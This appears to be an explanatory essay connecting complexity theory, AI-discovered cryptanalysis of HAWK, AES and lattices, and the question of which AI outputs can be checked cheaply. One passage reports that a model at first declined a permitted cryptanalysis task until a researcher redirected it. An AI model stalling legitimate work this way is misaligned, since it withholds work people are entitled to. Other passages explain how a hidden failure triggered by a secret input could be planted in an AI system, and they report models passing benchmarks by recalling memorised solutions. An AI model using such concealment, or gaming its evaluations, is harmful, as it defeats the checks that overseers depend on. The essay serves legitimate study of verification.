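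If no pair of applications breaks the income rule, no output of Levin's search passes the test, so the search runs forever. To stop it and conclude that the network is safe, the bank would need to know how long a successful search can take.

Some problems would stay hard even with a fast, practical algorithm for NP-complete problems. Deciding whether a program with unlimited memory will ever break a rule would still be impossible in general. Solving chess on an n × n board with no limit on the number of moves would still provably take exponential time.

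The algorithm also would not tell the bank what to ask for. A network that refuses every applicant satisfies the income rule, so the bank would have to add that the network must predict repayments well, and perhaps that it must not infer an applicant's religion from an address. It would need a program to test each requirement. The bank could train a test on examples that people had rated, but a test that is right in 99% of ordinary cases may be wrong in most of the cases that a powerful search picks out, because the search accepts any network that passes, including those that pass by mistake.

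Attackers would have the same algorithm. A fraudster with a copy of the bank's network could search for the smallest set of lies that gets a loan approved. If the network obeyed a rule on every input, the fraudster would find no violations of that rule, but could still exploit anything the rules did not cover. Impagliazzo predicts that computers could learn to imitate any person or machine from samples of their behaviour. Identification would then have to rely on physical measurements, and information that anyone could reach over an insecure connection would in effect be public. Only a few methods of secrecy would survive, such as the one-time pad, which requires the two sides to share in advance a random key as long as the message.

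### Impagliazzo's five worlds

There are other possibilities between P = NP and a world with secure cryptography. Impagliazzo describes five worlds through a schoolteacher, Grouse, who wants to set the young Gauss a problem that Gauss cannot solve and then show the class the answer. In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or something close enough holds, and Grouse cannot succeed because Gauss can solve any problem whose answer Grouse can check. In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are hard to find, and Grouse may need a week to find one that takes Gauss more than a day. In Pessiland, Grouse can easily find problems that neither he nor Gauss can solve.

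Grouse succeeds in Minicrypt, where one-way functions exist, by picking the answer first and constructing a hard problem from it. In Cryptomania he can also agree on a problem and its answer with another pupil by talking aloud in class, even though Gauss is listening.

The last column of the table applies these descriptions to the search for inputs that make an AI system break a checkable rule.

| World | What is hard | Cryptography | Checking an AI system |
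|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Nothing in NP | Only methods that do not rely on hard problems, such as the one-time pad | A fast search finds a failure or establishes that there is none |
| Heuristica | Rare instances of NP problems, which are themselves hard to find | As in Algorithmica, for practical purposes | Works on typical systems, but perhaps not on the products of heavy optimisation |
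| Pessiland | Typical instances of some NP problems, including for whoever poses them | Almost none | Failures may be hard to find even in ordinary systems |
| Minicrypt | Inverting one-way functions | Signatures, and private codes between people who already share a secret | A developer can hide a failure that others cannot find, but can also prove facts about a secret system |
| Cryptomania | Also, recovering a secret that two strangers have agreed on in public | Public-key cryptography and nearly everything else | As in Minicrypt; an inspector could also run secret tests on a secret system |

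The entry for Heuristica follows from a problem Impagliazzo found with designing circuits in that world. The first stage, testing whether a circuit is correct, would work on most circuits. But the designer wants the smallest correct circuits, which are far from typical and could be the ones the test fails on. Trained networks also come from a long search, so a checker that worked on most networks could fail on them.

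Delays can also accumulate in Heuristica, because the time needed to solve a problem may depend on how long it took to find. In Impagliazzo's example, solving a problem takes twice as long as finding it, and each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes a day to find, the second arrives after 3 days, the third after 9 and the eleventh after 59,049 days, or more than 160 years. Engineers who repeatedly found a failure, retrained the network and looked for the next failure might face delays that grow in the same way.

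In Minicrypt, a developer can use a one-way function f to hide a failure. The developer picks a secret input x, computes y = f(x), and builds a system that breaks its rule only when f of the input equals y. An inspector may find y and the code for f inside the system, but has to invert f to find an input that triggers the failure.

A proof that P ≠ NP would still leave Heuristica and Pessiland possible, and neither has the cryptography that the internet relies on. Cryptography needs problems whose typical cases are hard, and nobody has shown that P ≠ NP guarantees any such problems in NP. The person who sets up a code must also know the key, so there has to be a fast way to produce hard problems together with their solutions. Aaronson shows that this is possible exactly when one-way functions exist. Given such a function f, one picks x, computes f(x), and translates "find an input that gives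 this output" into a 3-SAT formula. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Andrews, 2011) argues that P = NP would make every such function easy to invert, since the search for x is a problem in NP.

Most researchers believe we live in Cryptomania, but nobody has proved it. Even a proof that one-way functions exist would not show that public-key cryptography is secure. All known public-key systems depend on the hardness of particular problems, such as factoring large numbers, that have much more mathematical structure than 3-SAT. Someone could find a fast algorithm for one of these problems even if P and NP differ.

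## Whether AI threatens the assumptions behind cryptography

In 2026, AI models found better attacks on several cryptographic designs. None of the published attacks works against a system in everyday use. But in December, US agencies said AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some current systems. The agencies did not say what the discoveries were.

### What each system assumes

When a browser opens a secure web page, it agrees on a secret key with the server over a connection that anyone can read. The browser checks a digital signature to confirm that the server is genuine, then encrypts the traffic with the shared key. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Most schemes sign a short fingerprint of the message, called a hash. The function that computes the hash must be one for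 which nobody can find two inputs with the same output.

| System | Main use | What must be hard | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Signatures, key exchange | Finding the prime factors of a large number | Breaks it |
| Elliptic curves | Signatures, key exchange | Finding how many times someone added a point on a curve to itself (the discrete logarithm) | Breaks them |
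| ML-KEM, ML-DSA | Key exchange (ML-KEM), signatures (ML-DSA) | Finding short vectors in structured lattices | No practical attack known |
| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Inverting a hash function | No practical attack known |
| AES | Encryption with a shared key | Recovering the key faster than by trying them all | Speeds up the search, but longer keys make up for it |

In 1994, Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that breaks RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, but no existing quantum computer is large enough to run it on real keys. NIST, the US standards institute, issued ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA in 2024 as replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Cryptographers trust AES, which isn't based on a famous mathematical problem, because 25 years of attacks on it have failed.

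Cryptography needs typical instances of a problem to be hard, and for elliptic curves they are as hard as the worst ones. Daniel J. Bernstein explains why in *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog. If G is a public point on the curve and s is the private key, the public key is sG, meaning G added to itself s times. An attacker whose program finds s only for random public keys can still attack any particular key sG. The attacker picks a random number r, adds rG to the key, runs the program on the result to get s + r, and subtracts r.

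For lattices, the corresponding theorems apply only at dimensions much larger than those in use. ML-KEM's largest lattice dimension is 1,024, and Bernstein notes that the most careful proof, by Joel Gärtner in 2023, does not cover dimensions as low as 10,000. He adds that such theorems are not a clear sign of safety, since attackers can use the same translation between instances.

### Why RSA could fall while P ≠ NP holds

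Factoring can be stated as the yes-or-no problem of whether a number N has a divisor between 2 and k. Such a divisor is a certificate for a yes answer, and the full list of N's prime factors is a certificate for a no answer. For example, 8,633 has no divisor between 2 and 80 because its prime factors are 89 and 97. A verifier can multiply the factors and test each for primality in polynomial time. Factoring is therefore in both NP and coNP.

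This is strong evidence that factoring is not NP-complete. If it were, anyone could translate an unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula into a pair N and k for which the answer is no, and the prime factors of N would be a short certificate that the formula has no solution. Every problem in coNP would then have short certificates, so NP would equal coNP. Most theorists think these classes differ, although nobody has proved it.

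The same holds for discrete logarithms, where the logarithm itself certifies either a yes or a no answer. Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev showed in 2004 that approximate lattice problems of the kind used in cryptography are also in both NP and coNP. A fast algorithm for any of them would not settle whether P equals NP, and a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that systems based on these problems are secure.

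Factoring the public number is enough to break RSA, though nobody has shown that it is necessary. The number field sieve already factors large numbers far faster than brute force. The logarithm of the number of steps it takes grows only a little faster than the cube root of the number of digits. Work on the 896-bit RSA challenge in September 2026 did not produce a faster method. By the usual estimate for the sieve, factoring a 2,048-bit number, a common size for RSA keys, takes about 35 billion times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one.

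### HAWK and reduced AES

In July 2026 Anthropic reported two cryptographic attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected organisations. One was on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a NIST standard. The model took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in computing charges to find, develop and verify the attack. The researcher who supervised it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on how to organise the work.

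The attack lowered the estimated cost of recovering a key for HAWK-256 from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, that cuts the time from almost 600 years to less than five minutes. HAWK-256 is only a practice target. According to The Hacker News (2026), attacks on HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, the sizes meant for actual use, remain impractical. The improved attack still takes exponential time, but HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its former security, which removes much of its appeal. The design team withdrew HAWK from the NIST process the same month, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026).

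Such failures are normal in a standards competition. Anthropic points out that while NIST was standardising ML-KEM and ML-DSA, researchers broke several competing proposals, including SIKE, which they broke in an hour on a laptop. The attack on HAWK was new in how little expertise and money it took.

AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to judge the full cipher's security margin. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, also for about $100,000. At first the model declined to try, on the grounds that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. After a researcher told it to look for new ideas, it worked for about a week with a few further prompts. The attack does not work on the full cipher, and even for seven rounds the attacker needs encryptions of 2^105 (about 4 × 10^31) chosen messages.

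The improvement was larger on LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Anthropic says the model found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer, though the company had not finished studying it. On several better-known designs, including the hash function SHA-1, the gains were less than tenfold.

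### The quantum algorithm for structured lattices

The private key in ML-KEM is a list of small whole numbers. The public key contains sums of those numbers with known coefficients, and each sum is off by a small random error. Gaussian elimination would recover the private key quickly if the sums were exact, but each step combines the errors until they are too large for the key to be recovered.

Fully random coefficients would make the keys large, so the standards use structured lattices, in which the coefficients come in square blocks. Each row of a block is the row above shifted by one place, with the sign changed on the entry that wraps around. One row of 256 numbers therefore determines a block of 65,536. The smallest version of ML-KEM has a public key of 800 bytes, compared with 9,616 for FrodoKEM-640, which lacks this structure. Researchers have never settled whether the structure also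 helps an attacker.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results found by unreleased Claude models. The most prominent describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the structured problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers formed that week, analysed it in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). When blocks have n rows and the number of blocks is fixed, the algorithm runs in n^(O(log n)) time, up to polynomial factors. This quasi-polynomial running time is slower than any polynomial but far faster than an exponential. CIRG also mentions recent attacks for ordinary computers that draw on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but their running times are only slightly subexponential.

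CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. By comparison, trying every AES-128 key takes 2^128 steps, and NIST meant the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about that hard to break. With n = 256, the expression n^(log2 n) equals only 2^64, which would be alarming, but it leaves out the constant that the O hides in the exponent, and the exponent also grows with the number of blocks. By CIRG's estimate, the exponent at this size is above 125 instead of 8, since 2^1000 equals 256^125.

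To estimate roughly where the new algorithm might become faster than existing attacks, suppose that those attacks take 2^(n/2) steps, or 2^128 for n = 256. Suppose also that the new algorithm takes exactly 2^1000 steps at n = 256 and that its running time grows from there according to its formula. It would overtake the existing attacks at about n = 4,600, where both would need about 2^2300 steps. However, the actual standards reach higher security levels by adding blocks while keeping n at 256, and the algorithm's advantage appears only as n increases.

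### How reviewers judged the result

CIRG concluded that the attack falls far short of compromising the current standards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agreed and left its guidance unchanged, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), from Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, points out that the attack needs quantum computers that do not exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy to run.

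CIRG expects improvements in the near future but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break real keys. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, CIRG member Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM told Fortune that the gap between the theoretical result and a practical attack remains very large. Justin Drake, a researcher who works on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, agreed that the algorithm is impractical but said that "history points to large constants melting", according to The Block.

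The history of lattice attacks gives Drake's warning some support. Bernstein recalls a 2010 estimate that breaking a lattice of dimension 256 would take about 2^150 operations. Many later papers lowered such estimates a few bits at a time, and designers moved to much larger dimensions. Systems built on structured lattices have failed more dramatically. A quantum algorithm can break the standard structured form of Craig Gentry's 2009 system for computing on encrypted data in polynomial time. That form corresponds to a single block, and the designers of Kyber, the predecessor of ML-KEM, used several blocks partly in response to attacks on the single-block case. In June 2026 Bernstein asked whether using several blocks would continue to protect against such attacks. In theory it does not, because the November algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time for any fixed number of blocks.

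Anthropic said that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. It reported no better attack on mainstream unstructured systems, for either quantum or ordinary computers, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. The strength of this evidence depends on how much effort went into the models' search for attacks, so CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems withstood the attempts, and how much effort they spent on each.

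### Why a recovered key proves itself

A recovered secret key is a certificate that the attack worked. To test the attack on 13-round LEA, a researcher can choose a key at random, run the program and see whether it returns the same key. The researcher doesn't need to understand why the method works or trust the model that found it. Anthropic also released code that runs the HAWK attack from start to finish. A successful run proves less about larger keys, because the amount of computation needed to attack them still has to be calculated.

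The attack on seven-round AES requires 2^105 encryptions, more than anyone can collect, so the only way to check it is to follow the argument. Mythos Preview found the attack in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic expects human checking to become the bottleneck in cryptographic research.

The lattice algorithm is even harder to test. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits said that such findings are difficult to verify because the machines they target do not exist yet, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Even with a working quantum computer, researchers could test only a few input sizes, while an asymptotic claim covers all sizes beyond some point. Such a claim needs a proof, which may give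 no useful figure for the keys people actually use. CIRG had to estimate that figure separately, using AI models to help optimise the attack. Its estimate of more than 2^1000 operations applies to the attack as it stood in November, and a better version could need fewer.

Confirming that no practical attack exists is harder. Anthropic says it tested whether the algorithm could threaten widely deployed schemes and found that it could not. Failed attempts support this conclusion but do not prove it, just as finding some assignments that fail to satisfy a formula does not prove that no assignment satisfies it.

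### Rumours and undisclosed discoveries

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that on Friday 27 November, before the lattice papers came out, Scott Aaronson wrote of an upcoming "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" that would not endanger deployed systems. Anthropic's release three days later fits that description, but it is unconfirmed whether he meant this result.

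Speculation continued after the lattice papers. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US cybersecurity bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research. The NSA referred to several companies and continued to recommend the lattice-based standards.

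Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said he had been briefed on something that was "a big deal" and separate from Anthropic's papers. He advised people to treat anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves as affected, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*. Others tried to guess what he had heard. According to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the investor Nic Carter suggested that a laboratory might have found a faster way for ordinary computers to factor numbers or compute discrete logarithms. He also considered that the NSA might only be reacting to the lattice result. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the NSA's guidance as a possible reason to abandon some 256-bit elliptic curves sooner. Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* stresses that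 this is his reading of indirect wording.

None of these explanations had been confirmed as of 4 December 2026. The agencies had not named an affected algorithm or said that anyone had broken RSA or elliptic curves. In its guidance, the NSA suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. That would be strange advice if the agency thought RSA was completely broken, but it is compatible with a method that weakens shorter keys.

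Anyone with a practical way to break 2,048-bit RSA could prove it without revealing the method by publishing the factors of a challenge number of that size. That no one has done so is weak evidence against a breakthrough, since a company that had told the government about one would have good reasons to keep quiet until others had replaced their systems.

### Deadlines for replacing older systems

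Encrypted messages sent today are vulnerable to attacks that nobody has developed yet, because an eavesdropper can store the messages and decrypt them later. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. Signatures are less exposed to future attacks, because a forgery only works if someone still accepts the old scheme.

A June 2026 executive order requires US federal agencies to adopt post-quantum key exchange in their most important systems by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives 2035 as the target for the remaining systems. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

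Britain's NCSC advises organisations to finish initial planning by 2028, move high-priority systems by 2031 and complete the change by 2035. Cloudflare brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027 on 3 December, citing AI-accelerated research. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of browser connections to Cloudflare's network already had post-quantum encryption but still relied on older certificates to establish identity.

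CIRG supports moving quickly to ML-KEM and ML-DSA even though the new result lowers confidence in them, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also backed a faster move to the NIST standards in a joint statement on 2 December, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*.

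### Combining algorithms and keeping them replaceable

In a hybrid connection, the browser and the server agree on one secret using elliptic-curve key exchange and another using ML-KEM, then combine the two into a single key. An eavesdropper has to break both methods to learn that key.

Bernstein argues that keeping the elliptic curve adds almost no overhead and protects against both mistakes in newer software and unexpected mathematical advances. Most ML-KEM libraries have needed repairs against KyberSlash, an attack that uses small differences in running time to learn about secrets. In a June 2026 debate over a standard for web connections, a supporter of using ML-KEM alone argued that no known attack used the structure of its lattices to beat general methods at the sizes in use. Bernstein replied that a February paper had claimed such an attack, with a gain of a few bits.

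This combination would not protect against a practical version of the November algorithm, which runs on a quantum computer, because a machine large enough to run it could presumably break the elliptic curve too. Protection would require two methods that both resist quantum attack and have different mathematical foundations, such as ML-KEM and HQC. NIST has chosen HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, as a backup for key exchange. For signatures, SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions, but its smallest signatures are 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA. CIRG wants NIST to standardise more designs with varied foundations, even if they are less efficient.

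CIRG also advises organisations to build systems in which they can replace one algorithm without redesigning the rest. To do this, an organisation has to find out where it uses cryptography and leave enough memory and processing power for larger keys. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust among the NSA's priorities. These let a device check its basic software when it starts, and may be impossible to change after purchase.

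### AI safeguards that rely on cryptography

Developers can use the same tools to protect AI models. They compute a hash of a model's weights and sign the hash, and a server refuses to load any file that does not match. Someone who could forge the signature could substitute an altered model, perhaps one with a hidden failure that only a secret input triggers. A valid signature shows only that the developer approved the weights, not that the model behaves well.

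In hardware attestation, a chip uses a private key to sign a statement of what software it has loaded. A customer can use this to check that a cloud provider is running the promised model, and researchers have proposed similar methods for verifying limits on AI training. A provider that could recover the chip's private key from the matching public key could run a different model and still produce a statement with a valid signature.

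Encryption also protects model weights in storage and in transit. A thief who copies an encrypted file, along with the public-key exchange that protects its AES key, can keep both and decrypt the weights if someone later finds a way to break the exchange. Switching to new algorithms after the theft would not protect that copy.

Signatures on model weights are fairly easy to replace, since the developer can sign the same file again with a different algorithm and distribute a new public key. Attestation keys can be much harder to change if the manufacturer has built them into the chip. If a data centre's chips had only an elliptic-curve key and someone broke that curve, the data centre would have to replace the chips or stop relying on their attestation reports.

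## Which AI outputs can be checked cheaply

How much work it takes to check an AI output depends on the claim being checked. Anyone can confirm a recovered secret key by using it, whatever method or model produced it. Few of the things people ask AI systems for are this easy to check, and in many cases nobody has said precisely what a good answer would be.

### Sorting outputs by what they claim

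The classes in the table describe how hard the worst cases get as a task grows, so a small or well-structured case in any class may still be easy to check.

| Claim | Worked case | What settles it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This answer meets the conditions" | 10,403 = 101 × 103, or a timetable for 40 exams | Multiply the factors; look for a student with two exams at once | NP: the answer is its own certificate |
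| "This code has no vulnerability" | A routine that reads a 64-bit number and must never crash | One crashing input refutes it; testing every input takes 2^64 runs | coNP, if input size and running time are limited |
| "No better plan exists" | A round trip through 20 towns | One shorter trip refutes it; there are about 6 × 10^16 trips to rule out | coNP |
| "This opening move wins" | A game in which each player has 20 turns and ten options per turn | A good answer to each of 10^20 sequences of replies | PSPACE |
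| "You should take the other job" | A choice between a secure post and a better-paid one | Nothing, until someone says what would make the advice good | None |

John D. Cook (2024), who is not the Cook of the 1971 theorem, uses factoring in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* as an example of a task where checking an answer is far easier than finding one. For such tasks, it hardly matters that generative AI is unreliable. A model that is right once in a hundred attempts needs about a hundred attempts on average to find a correct answer, and the check discards the failures.

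The claim that code has no vulnerability covers every input, and testing can easily miss an input that exposes one. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo show a program with a branch that runs only if the hash of the input equals 10. With a good hash function, random tests will almost never reach that branch. The slides also include the warning "You can only verify what you have specified." A crash is easy to specify, but a program can also leak a secret through small differences in its running time, as many ML-KEM libraries did. Those libraries would have passed a check against a specification that left out timing.

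A claim that no better plan exists sometimes has a short certificate. Suppose a navigation system reports that the quickest drive between two towns takes 50 minutes. As a certificate, it can give every town a number, with 0 for the start and 50 for the destination, chosen so that the numbers at the two ends of any road differ by at most the minutes needed to drive it. The number then rises by no more than the minutes driven, so every route from 0 to 50 takes at least 50 minutes. The check takes one subtraction per road. Nobody knows a certificate that is always this short for round trips such as Helsgaun's.

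How hard it is to check an AI system's play in a game depends on what the system outputs. Deciding whether an opening move wins is a PSPACE problem, and writing out a full strategy may take exponential space. If the strategy is given as a fast program, a single line of play in which the program loses refutes the claim that it always wins, so deciding whether that claim is true is in coNP. A company makes the same kind of claim when it says its negotiating agent can never be talked into a bad deal, since that claim covers every possible conversation.

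Most real outputs mix claims that are easy to check with claims that are hard to check. In a business plan, a spreadsheet can check the arithmetic, but confirming that no supplier is cheaper requires checking every supplier's price, and the claim that customers will like the product can't be tested until they try it.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Several plans for making AI systems safe would have AI systems do much of the research and people check the results. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who have both led alignment research at OpenAI, have defended this approach because they think evaluating research is easier than doing it. Everyday experience partly supports them, since reviewing a paper usually takes less time than writing one, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to program.

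John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that checking an answer is not, in general, easier than finding one. People who believe otherwise often have P versus NP in mind, but NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would not show that checking is easier for any other task.

His counterexample comes from the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program halts. Defenders of checking reply that a customer does not have to judge every program, and can refuse one that is hard to judge, such as a program that stops only when it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, and ask for another. The customer could accept only programs in which every loop has a fixed number of repetitions and no routine calls itself. This rule rejects every program that runs forever, along with many good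 ones.

The reply works for halting because the rule is exact and the customer can tell which programs it covers. A reviewer of a research proposal often can't tell which flaws they are unable to detect. If the system that wrote the proposal is also looking for flaws the reviewer will miss, the reviewer's method is reliable only if it works on every proposal the system could write.

Other tasks are hard to check for reasons unrelated to computation. Someone choosing among 200 refrigerators could finish instantly with a formula that scored each one, but they have no such formula, and may discover only after a month that the compressor in the one they bought hums at night. Software buyers who want a guarantee about a contractor's code have the same difficulty, because stating exactly what the code should do can take as much work as writing it.

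Checking a precise statement about a program is commonly believed to be easier than finding a true one, and Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of this in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. They also prove a form of Rice's theorem that applies to both tasks, so no method always works for either.

Alignment research contains work of all these kinds. A reviewer can rerun an experiment or follow a proof, so Christiano and Leike's position is well supported for that work. It is much harder to confirm that a training method never produces a deceptive model, and there is no agreed test for whether a research team has chosen the right problem. Wentworth's objection is strongest for these last two kinds of question, which include many that safety depends on.

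### Which tasks suit training

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) makes a narrower claim, about which tasks companies can train models to do. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so every attempt needs a score. Wei's law, according to NOTA6's Chinese-language summary of the essay, *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (2026), is that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. The summary lists five features that help: answers are objectively right or wrong, a check takes seconds, a computer can run many checks at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the result ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them.

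Adding two 900-digit numbers is about as hard as checking the sum, according to Wei's announcement of the essay, which OKX reposted. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. According to NOTA6, verifying every fact in an article can take longer than writing it, and testing a scientific hypothesis may take years. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, for instance by writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or tests for a program.

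These features describe the check a company actually runs, which may not cover everything the company wants. Wei says that building a website like Instagram takes engineers years, while anyone can quickly verify that it works. A few minutes of clicking shows whether photographs load, but not whether some unusual request would reveal a stranger's private messages. If training rewards only passing the clicking test, it gives the model no incentive to protect those messages.

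*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* shows that generating text under constraints can go from intractable to tractable with access to a verifier that determines, at any point in the text, whether some continuation would satisfy the constraints. The method of solving 3-SAT by setting one variable at a time uses the same idea. But judging an unfinished answer can be far harder than judging a finished one. For 3-SAT, deciding whether a partial assignment can be extended to a satisfying one is itself NP-complete.

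### How well models check answers

When no program can check an answer, developers often ask a language model to judge it. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this judging improves accuracy. Models answered each question 128 times, judged each answer once, and discarded the answers they rated poorly. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If 40% of all the answers are right and 55% of the remaining ones are, the gap is 15 percentage points.

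On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models had almost no gap or a negative one, so judging their own answers didn't help them. With some methods of judging, the gap as a share of the room for improvement rose steadily with training compute. Song and colleagues also had models judge each other's answers. Results improved more when the judge was stronger, but less when the model writing the answers was stronger, because its mistakes were harder to detect.

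Every problem in NP has a fast program for checking solutions, but a language model may still fail to carry out the check reliably. Sudoku, generalised to boards of any size, is a standard example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four puzzles, where a short program can check a solution by looking at 12 groups of four numbers. In the Qwen-2 family, only the largest model gained from judging its own solutions, going from 8.8% to 25.8% correct. The next largest solved 2.1% and gained nothing. These models date from 2024 and had not been trained to follow instructions, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

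The gap closed within two or three rounds of training a model on the answers it had kept. The model's first answers improved, but it produced fewer distinct correct answers across many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that it had been discarding rare correct answers.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a different quantity. Its gap is the share of questions for which a model produces at least one right answer, minus the share for which the checker picks a right one. A large gap therefore means that the checker is missing right answers, whereas a large gap in Song's sense means that the checker is helping.

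In one experiment, Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, answered each question 100 times, and 33 other models scored the answers. A system called Weaver combined the scores, giving more weight to the more accurate judges. Weaver learns which judges are accurate mainly from how often they agree, using correct answers for only 1% of the questions. If judges make mistakes independently, those that agree with the others more than chance would predict are probably the accurate ones.

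| Way of choosing among the answers | Average accuracy on four tests |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Average the scores of ten highly ranked judges | 69.1% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect checker | 91.9% |

Weaver closed most of the gap to a perfect checker by weighting ten judges, whereas averaging them barely helped. The gap may be partly overstated, because three of the four tests are multiple choice and a hundred attempts can include the right option by luck. Judges tend to make the same mistakes on hard questions, so each additional judge contributed less. Weaver did poorly at identifying correct answers on a harder mathematics set that had few of them.

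Facts differ from puzzles because a model cannot work out who won a match if its training data never included the result. On trivia questions, Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one point, even for a model that answered 41% correctly. In *The Future of Facts*, however, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could supply the answer themselves. They trained eight models on paraphrases of 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models kept the ability to judge answers longer than the ability to supply them.

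The two results are compatible because Song's models judged their own answers, while Davidson's judged answers that someone else proposed. Judging is also easier to get right by chance, since guessing scores 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test and almost nothing on an open question. Even so, Davidson and colleagues found that judging accuracy was well above 50% at a stage when recall was near zero. They saw a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024.

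The researchers then replaced the invented facts with new versions and continued training. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked whether a particular answer was right, they still accepted the old one as well as the new one. A model used to check a news report could therefore approve a statement that stopped being true years ago. When describing other kinds of gap, Davidson and colleagues write that finding solutions is "provably harder" than checking them for many problems, but no such proof is known for NP-complete problems, where it would settle P versus NP.

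### When tests stand in for correctness

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that companies long used to compare models. Each task comes from a bug that someone reported and fixed in a public software project. The model gets the bug report and the old code and has to write a fix. To pass, the fix must satisfy a set of tests that the model cannot see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks, or 59.4% of those audited and about 16% of the whole set.

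In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One task required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical routine, but the tests checked fixes for three.

Failing these tests showed only that the code differed from the original programmer's, so a failure was not a counterexample that proved the code wrong. Passing could also be misleading, because every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included a parameter, recalled from the software's published release history, that the tests required but the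 description did not.

OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-bench Pro, on which leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that set too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that they accepted incomplete fixes. Engineers found overly lax tests in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review that relied more on AI agents found them in 4.1%.

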